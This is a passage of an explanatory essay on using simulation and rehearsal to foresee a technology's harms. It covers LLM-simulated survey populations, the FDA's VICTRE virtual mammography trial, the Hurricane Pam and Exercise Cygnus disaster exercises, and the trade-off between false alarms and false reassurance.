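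| How much people's answers varied | 0.31 | 0.92 |

These are good results for an older model, GPT-4.1, answering new questions. Two simple statistical methods ranked the average answers much less accurately, with correlations of about 0.2. But a simulation can rank answers well and still make large errors. This one predicted that 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past day, when only 37.5 per cent had. Bafna and colleagues also found that the simulated residents agreed with one another too much.

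Simulated populations often vary too little, which is a serious fault if researchers want the agents to influence each other. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulated answers based on demographic facts varied 70 per cent as much as real ones, and those based on interviews and surveys varied 87 per cent as much. Suppose a simulation of the 100 potential app users got their average right but had only 87 per cent of the real variety. Even the keenest person would then need more than six other users before starting, so the simulation would predict no users for an app that everyone would in fact adopt. Few real technologies depend on such small differences, but the example shows why accurate individual answers do not guarantee an accurate forecast for a society.

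### Predicting the effect of a change

Someone assessing a new technology needs to know what it would change. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50 to 54 per cent after a campaign, but a simulation predicts a fall from 52 to 51 per cent. Both predicted levels are within three points of the true ones, but the simulation gets the direction of the campaign's effect wrong.

Early results on predicting such effects were encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The version later published in *Nature* found that correlations stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when the model was trained, but that the model systematically exaggerated effect sizes.

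Survey answers are easier to simulate than behavior. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate change. Three language models matched individuals' responses almost as well as simple statistical models that had learned from real responses, but their errors in predicting the effects of the experiment's 11 messages and exercises were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic responses made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

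The errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among real people, compared with 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt, among people simulated by one of the models. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people. The three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may make smaller errors. Even so, Li and Ji are right that realistic answers are not enough to show that a simulation can predict the effect of a change.

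Stronger models can forecast some effects without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans for economics experiments and asked them to predict the results, which came out after the models' training data ended. Half of the forecasts from the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, were within 0.053 standard deviations of the real effect, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers was used as the forecast. A policymaker might do better to ask a strong model directly than to build a virtual town, although Vivalt did not compare the two approaches. The effects of a transformative technology would be harder to predict than the results of these experiments, which Vivalt suggests may have been easy to predict because many of them only slightly change what economists already believed.

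A forecast for a metro closure shows how much a simulation can depend on existing knowledge. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a language model on more than 12 million published survey results and other statistics for groups in about 40 countries. The model was good at predicting how groups differ on familiar kinds of survey, but general-purpose models were more accurate on new questions. Imam, whose company sells a simulation platform based on the model, then applied it to the planned closure of a metro section for several months.

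A standard planning formula predicted that 9.3 per cent of affected riders would change their behaviour, for example by driving or travelling at another time. The language model adjusted this to 11.8 per cent and predicted more change among riders under 40. Without the formula as a starting point, the model predicted 45 per cent, and its predictions hardly differed between long and short delays. Transport planners have such formulas because they have seen many delays before, but nobody has one for a technology that does not exist yet.

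Imam has recorded the forecast in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that researchers can score it after the closure.

### A technology that nobody has used

Language models learned about people from a world without the new technology, and the people researchers interview haven't lived with it either. An interview in 1995 might have shown that someone was sociable and easily bored, but not how many hours a day they would later spend on a smartphone. Huang acknowledges that agents rely on fixed interviews and do not learn as people do, so a simulation covering 10 to 30 years could miss new kinds of behaviour.

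A language model can still draw on what happened with earlier technologies, as a historian would, and this may sometimes correctly predict how people will respond to a new one. Researchers will find it hard to tell when, because the outcomes of past technologies are already in the model's training data, and those of future technologies may take decades to appear.

Researchers can partly test a simulation by using it to make short-term forecasts. Before a driverless taxi service opens in a new city, for example, they could register the simulation's prediction of how often pedestrians will step out in front of the cars, then compare it with the first month's results. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, similarly recommends starting with scenarios that people can verify. If the simulation got the first month wrong, that would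 be a good reason not to trust its predictions for the next ten years, though getting it right would not show that it could predict that far ahead.

A simulation doesn't have to meet as high a standard if people use it only to get ideas. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that social simulations are useful mainly for uncovering patterns and suggesting hypotheses. If simulated employers stop hiring trainees after AI arrives, officials can look for the same change in hiring data, though the simulation doesn't show that real employers will stop.

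Publishing a forecast may also change what people do. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* (Chen, Griffith and colleagues, 2013), people played a game in which a virtual disease spread among them. Players were more likely to pay for protection when the game showed more infections. A forecast of many infections could have a similar effect.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a town would catch a disease if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast f prevents half a point of infections. The share of people who become infected is then:

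infected = 40 − 0.5 × f

If forecasters publish 40 per cent, only 20 per cent will become infected. An accurate forecast would have to allow for people's reaction to it. Setting the forecast equal to the result gives f = 40 / 1.5, or about 27 per cent. But the forecasters would need to know how strongly people react to forecasts, which is another prediction about behaviour.

For a premortem, the 40 per cent figure would be more useful to publish, because publishing it leads to fewer infections. But afterwards it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had prevented harm or exaggerated it, as with the early warnings about machine learning and discrimination. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret until the epidemic was over, but then nobody could use it to protect themselves.

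## Do simulation and rehearsal lead to earlier action?

A forecast of harm is useful only if people get it early enough and then act on it. Medicine provides some evidence that simulation can help people learn about a technology sooner, but it is less clear that they act sooner on what they learn. The American and British governments each rehearsed a disaster in detail, but still had much of the follow-up work to finish when a similar disaster happened.

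### A breast-imaging trial with virtual patients

Ordinary digital mammography produces a flat X-ray image of the breast. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image. A trial that ran from 2012 to 2016 was meant to show American regulators that tomosynthesis could replace the older method. In the trial, 326 women had both scans and so received two doses of radiation. Thirty-one radiologists read the images.

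Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then repeated the trial on a computer, in a project called VICTRE, described in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018). They generated 2,986 virtual breasts, each with a random arrangement of fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels. They compressed the breasts as a scanner would and inserted tumours or clusters of calcium specks, which can be a sign of cancer, into about two-thirds of them. A program traced simulated X-rays through each breast, and 30 computer readers judged the images.

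Both trials scored each method by the chance that a reader would find an image with a lesion more suspicious than one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1.

| Result | Human trial | Virtual trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| Tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | +0.043 | +0.059 |
| Gain for solid masses | +0.065 | +0.090 |
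| Gain for calcium specks | −0.047 | +0.027 |

The virtual trial had the same overall result as the human one, and Badano and colleagues conclude that regulators would have made a similar decision based on it. But the two trials gave opposite results for calcium specks. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that virtual patients keep perfectly still, which makes tiny specks look sharper. The human trial also defined calcified lesions more broadly and had only 29 of them.

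The readers had an easier job than radiologists do, because they knew exactly where a lesion might be. The researchers had also adjusted the lesions beforehand until mammography performed about as well as in published studies. They did not look at tomosynthesis results while doing this, so comparing the methods was still a fair test of the simulation.

VICTRE took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and used an estimated one-third of the resources. The main computation took two weeks. Much of the remaining time went into building and checking the models, so a second trial of a similar machine should be quicker. However, the human trial had already finished, so the simulation didn't provide earlier evidence about tomosynthesis. It also left some questions about the two methods unsettled. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan,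 Aycock and colleagues, 2024) notes that a trial with more than 100,000 real patients was under way to compare them.

### What the FDA accepts

The FDA lets manufacturers use simulation as part of their evidence that a medical device is safe or effective (Pathmanathan, *FDA Guidance and Regulatory Science Tools for Computational Modeling in Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency issued its final guidance on judging such evidence in November 2023 (Exponent, *Final FDA guidance establishes a risk-informed framework*, 2023). Manufacturers have to show that their model is credible for the particular question they are using it to answer. The guidance covers physics-based models but not standalone machine learning, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* (2026).

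Simulation is most useful where a real test would be dangerous. One method that Pathmanathan and colleagues review uses 15 virtual bodies, some of them pregnant, to calculate how much a metal implant would heat the surrounding tissue during an MRI scan.

Simulation can also make a human trial smaller. Statisticians can count the virtual patients as a certain number of real ones, and reduce that number if the real results disagree with the simulated ones. Suppose a trial needs 300 patients and the virtual ones count as 60, so the company recruits 240. The trial may answer its main question just as well, but it is less likely to reveal unexpected side effects, because a virtual patient cannot have a reaction that nobody put into the model. If none of the 240 real patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.25 per cent on its risk, compared with 1 per cent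 for 300 real patients.

Recent changes in drug testing affect the stage before human trials. In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule clarifying that companies can, where appropriate, use methods other than animal tests to check a drug's safety at this stage (FDA (2026)). It has also drafted guidance on using computer models of the body to choose the first human dose, according to RAPS's *Industry seeks clarity, flexibility, harmonization in guidance for QSP approach*. Such a model could have prevented the injuries in the TGN1412 trial only if its builders had known how human immune cells differ from those of monkeys.

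### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998 a hurricane heading for New Orleans turned away at the last moment. Much of the city lies below sea level behind levees. The near miss prompted Louisiana's emergency planners to ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 2000 to pay for a disaster plan, but the money didn't arrive until 2004. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, attributes the delay to budget problems, staff transfers and disagreements about what the plan should cover.

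In July 2004 about 300 officials spent eight days working through an imaginary storm called Pam. Its 120-mile-an-hour winds pushed water over the levees and put most of the city under 10 to 20 feet of water. In the scenario, more than a million people left their homes and as many as 60,000 died, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). It also included hospitals running out of generator fuel and rescue workers who were themselves victims.

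The officials produced a 120-page draft plan and intended to fill the gaps at later meetings. They had to postpone one in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. The meeting on transport did not take place until late July 2005. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived, ready to move people after their rescue. They judged this part of the planning less than 10 per cent complete. The city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers.

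A contractor delivered a draft transport plan on August 27, 2005, two days before Katrina struck. No level of government had arranged the buses. Rescuers followed the Pam plan by taking people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground, and some of those people went on to medical stations like those the plan described. Others waited on dry ground for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

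After FEMA cut the budget, the organisers dropped two important parts of the exercise. One was evacuation before the storm, for which the state already had plans. The other was the possibility that the levees would break instead of just overflowing, and some did break during Katrina. The scenario's death toll was also much too high. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, perhaps partly because it passed about 15 miles east of the city.

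The Senate's investigators found that the exercise improved the response, but that "too little was done to act on the plans". A House committee criticized the government's overall performance more harshly, concluding that "passivity did the most damage", according to The New York Sun's *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus infected up to half the population and could have caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

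The report listed 22 lessons. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. Nobody had an overview of all the plans, some of which named organisations that no longer existed. Public Health England recommended a single account of who would do what, emergency laws drafted in advance, research into how the public would react, and more capacity to expand care and deal with the dead.

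Ministers set up a board in March 2017 to do this work by early 2018. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a senior official warned within months that the work had too few staff. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. Some work, including a draft emergency bill, was complete when Covid-19 arrived, but 14 of the 22 lessons were still unfinished in June 2020. The Inquiry did not accept that Brexit fully explained the delay, because the board was going to miss its deadline anyway.

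Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". A minister who had heard only that Britain was unprepared might have asked more questions.

Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations. The exercise's scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody practised stopping it. Before Covid-19, no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

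A smaller exercise, Exercise Alice, had come closer in February 2016, when officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and asked for a briefing on how South Korea had controlled MERS the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. It partly carried out some of them but did not produce the briefing on South Korea. The Inquiry found that nobody in the department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

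### When preparations did change

A rehearsal in March 2015 was followed by better results. Four English hospital centres tested whether they could handle patients with Ebola and found they could cope with one but would have serious trouble with several. Soon afterwards, the health service created a programme for dangerous infections, which commissioned four new treatment centres for airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. The Inquiry calls this programme a notable success in preparing for small outbreaks.

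This programme had a specific task, which was to open a few beds. The Cygnus board also had an owner and a deadline, but its work depended on many organisations, and officials could move its staff elsewhere when something more urgent came up. The Ebola exercise also took place during a real epidemic in West Africa that had already reached Britain. The exercise may not have been the main reason for the programme, since a health service official told the Inquiry that the programme was mainly a response to the continuing threat of airborne diseases such as MERS.

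Real outbreaks seem to prompt more preparation than rehearsals do. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used them against Covid-19 in January 2020.

Britain's latest exercise, Pegasus, corrected one of Cygnus's omissions. In the autumn of 2025 thousands of people practised responding to an invented virus, from its first appearance through attempts to contain it to limiting the damage (Parallel Parliament (2025)). In March 2026 the government published a new pandemic strategy, with about £1 billion for health protection. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* states that early findings from Pegasus directly informed the strategy. But the UK government had also committed to its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* in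 response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, so the pandemic itself probably did more than the exercise to secure the money.

The Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of every exercise and an action plan within six. The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the main exercise days, although the government had planned a final session on recovery for the summer (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A publication deadline at least lets outsiders see what remains undone. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court for it.

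These few cases cannot show how often rehearsals lead to action. Official inquiries investigate disasters, so an exercise that led to good preparations and an uneventful emergency would attract little attention.

New products have one advantage over disaster plans because someone can refuse to release them. A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of scanner until the FDA has decided on it, so trial results reach someone who has to make a decision. New Orleans, by contrast, could enter another hurricane season with an unfinished plan without anyone's permission. AI companies can give their own staff the power to block a release, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

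### Testing remedies before the cause is certain

A product already in use may change before anyone can prove that it is harmful. The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias made this argument about digital technology in the journal *Science* in 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies leave safety research to independent scientists but withhold the data and money those scientists need, so good evidence of cause and effect arrives late or not at all. Governments find it harder to regulate without that evidence, which gives companies less reason to pay for safety research.

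Orben and Matias propose testing remedies while researchers are still investigating the harm. Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected would decide how much evidence justifies starting such a test. The panels would require less evidence if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Public registries of reported harms, like those for car crashes, would help researchers notice problems sooner.

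Suppose parents suspect a video app of keeping teenagers awake. Researchers could switch off autoplay at night for a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, then compare how well the two halves slept. If those without autoplay slept better, the researchers would have found a remedy and some evidence of the cause. If there was no difference, the app might still be keeping teenagers awake through something other than autoplay.

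The proposal is convincing for remedies that are cheap and easy to reverse, but weaker for bans and expensive redesigns, which can themselves do harm. A company's secrecy is a good reason to start a test, but it is not evidence that the product is dangerous. If an app changes every week, a test of a remedy can go out of date as quickly as a study of a harm.

### False alarms and false reassurance

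Earlier warnings are not always better, because some will be wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new products have a serious fault, and a simulator detects half of these faults but also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the sound products. Only 10 of its 108 warnings will be correct. If pausing to investigate each warning would prevent the harm from the detected faults, pausing is worthwhile only when a fault would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a pause. This condition is easily met when a fault could kill people and a pause lasts a few weeks, but not when the fault is minor or the pause lasts several years.

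Preparing for one danger can also take resources from preparing for another. The staff who left Britain's pandemic work in 2018 and 2019 were preparing for a no-deal exit from the EU, which never happened. The preparation could still have been reasonable, and ministers told the Inquiry that it had left Britain with extra staff and larger stocks of medicine when Covid-19 arrived. The influenza pandemic of 2009 was so mild that many of the stockpiles went unused, and the Inquiry thinks the experience gave governments a false sense of security.

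A clean simulation can do the same. In the example, 892 products pass, including 10 with a serious fault. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, which is useful but hardly proof of safety. Suppose also that a staged trial would catch 80 per cent of serious faults, and that companies repair every fault they find:

| Checks before full release | Faulty products that reach everyone |
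|---|---|
| Staged trial only | 4 |
| Simulation only | 10 |
| Simulation, then a staged trial | 2 |

Adding the simulation to the trial halves the number of faulty products released, if the trial is as good at catching the faults the simulation missed as it is at catching the rest. Replacing the trial with it more than doubles the number. A company in a hurry will be tempted to skip the trial because the simulation costs less.

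Simulated results can also look more certain than they are. VICTRE's standard error for calcium specks was 0.004, an eighth of the human trial's, because the virtual trial had thousands of cases. That figure covers only chance variation among virtual patients, not the possibility that real patients move. A regulator who saw only the virtual result would have had no sign that the human trial leaned the other way.

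A company could also adjust its simulator until the product passes. The FDA's scientists guarded against this by finalizing their models before the pilot stage and publishing all their code and data, so others could check the virtual patients and the results.
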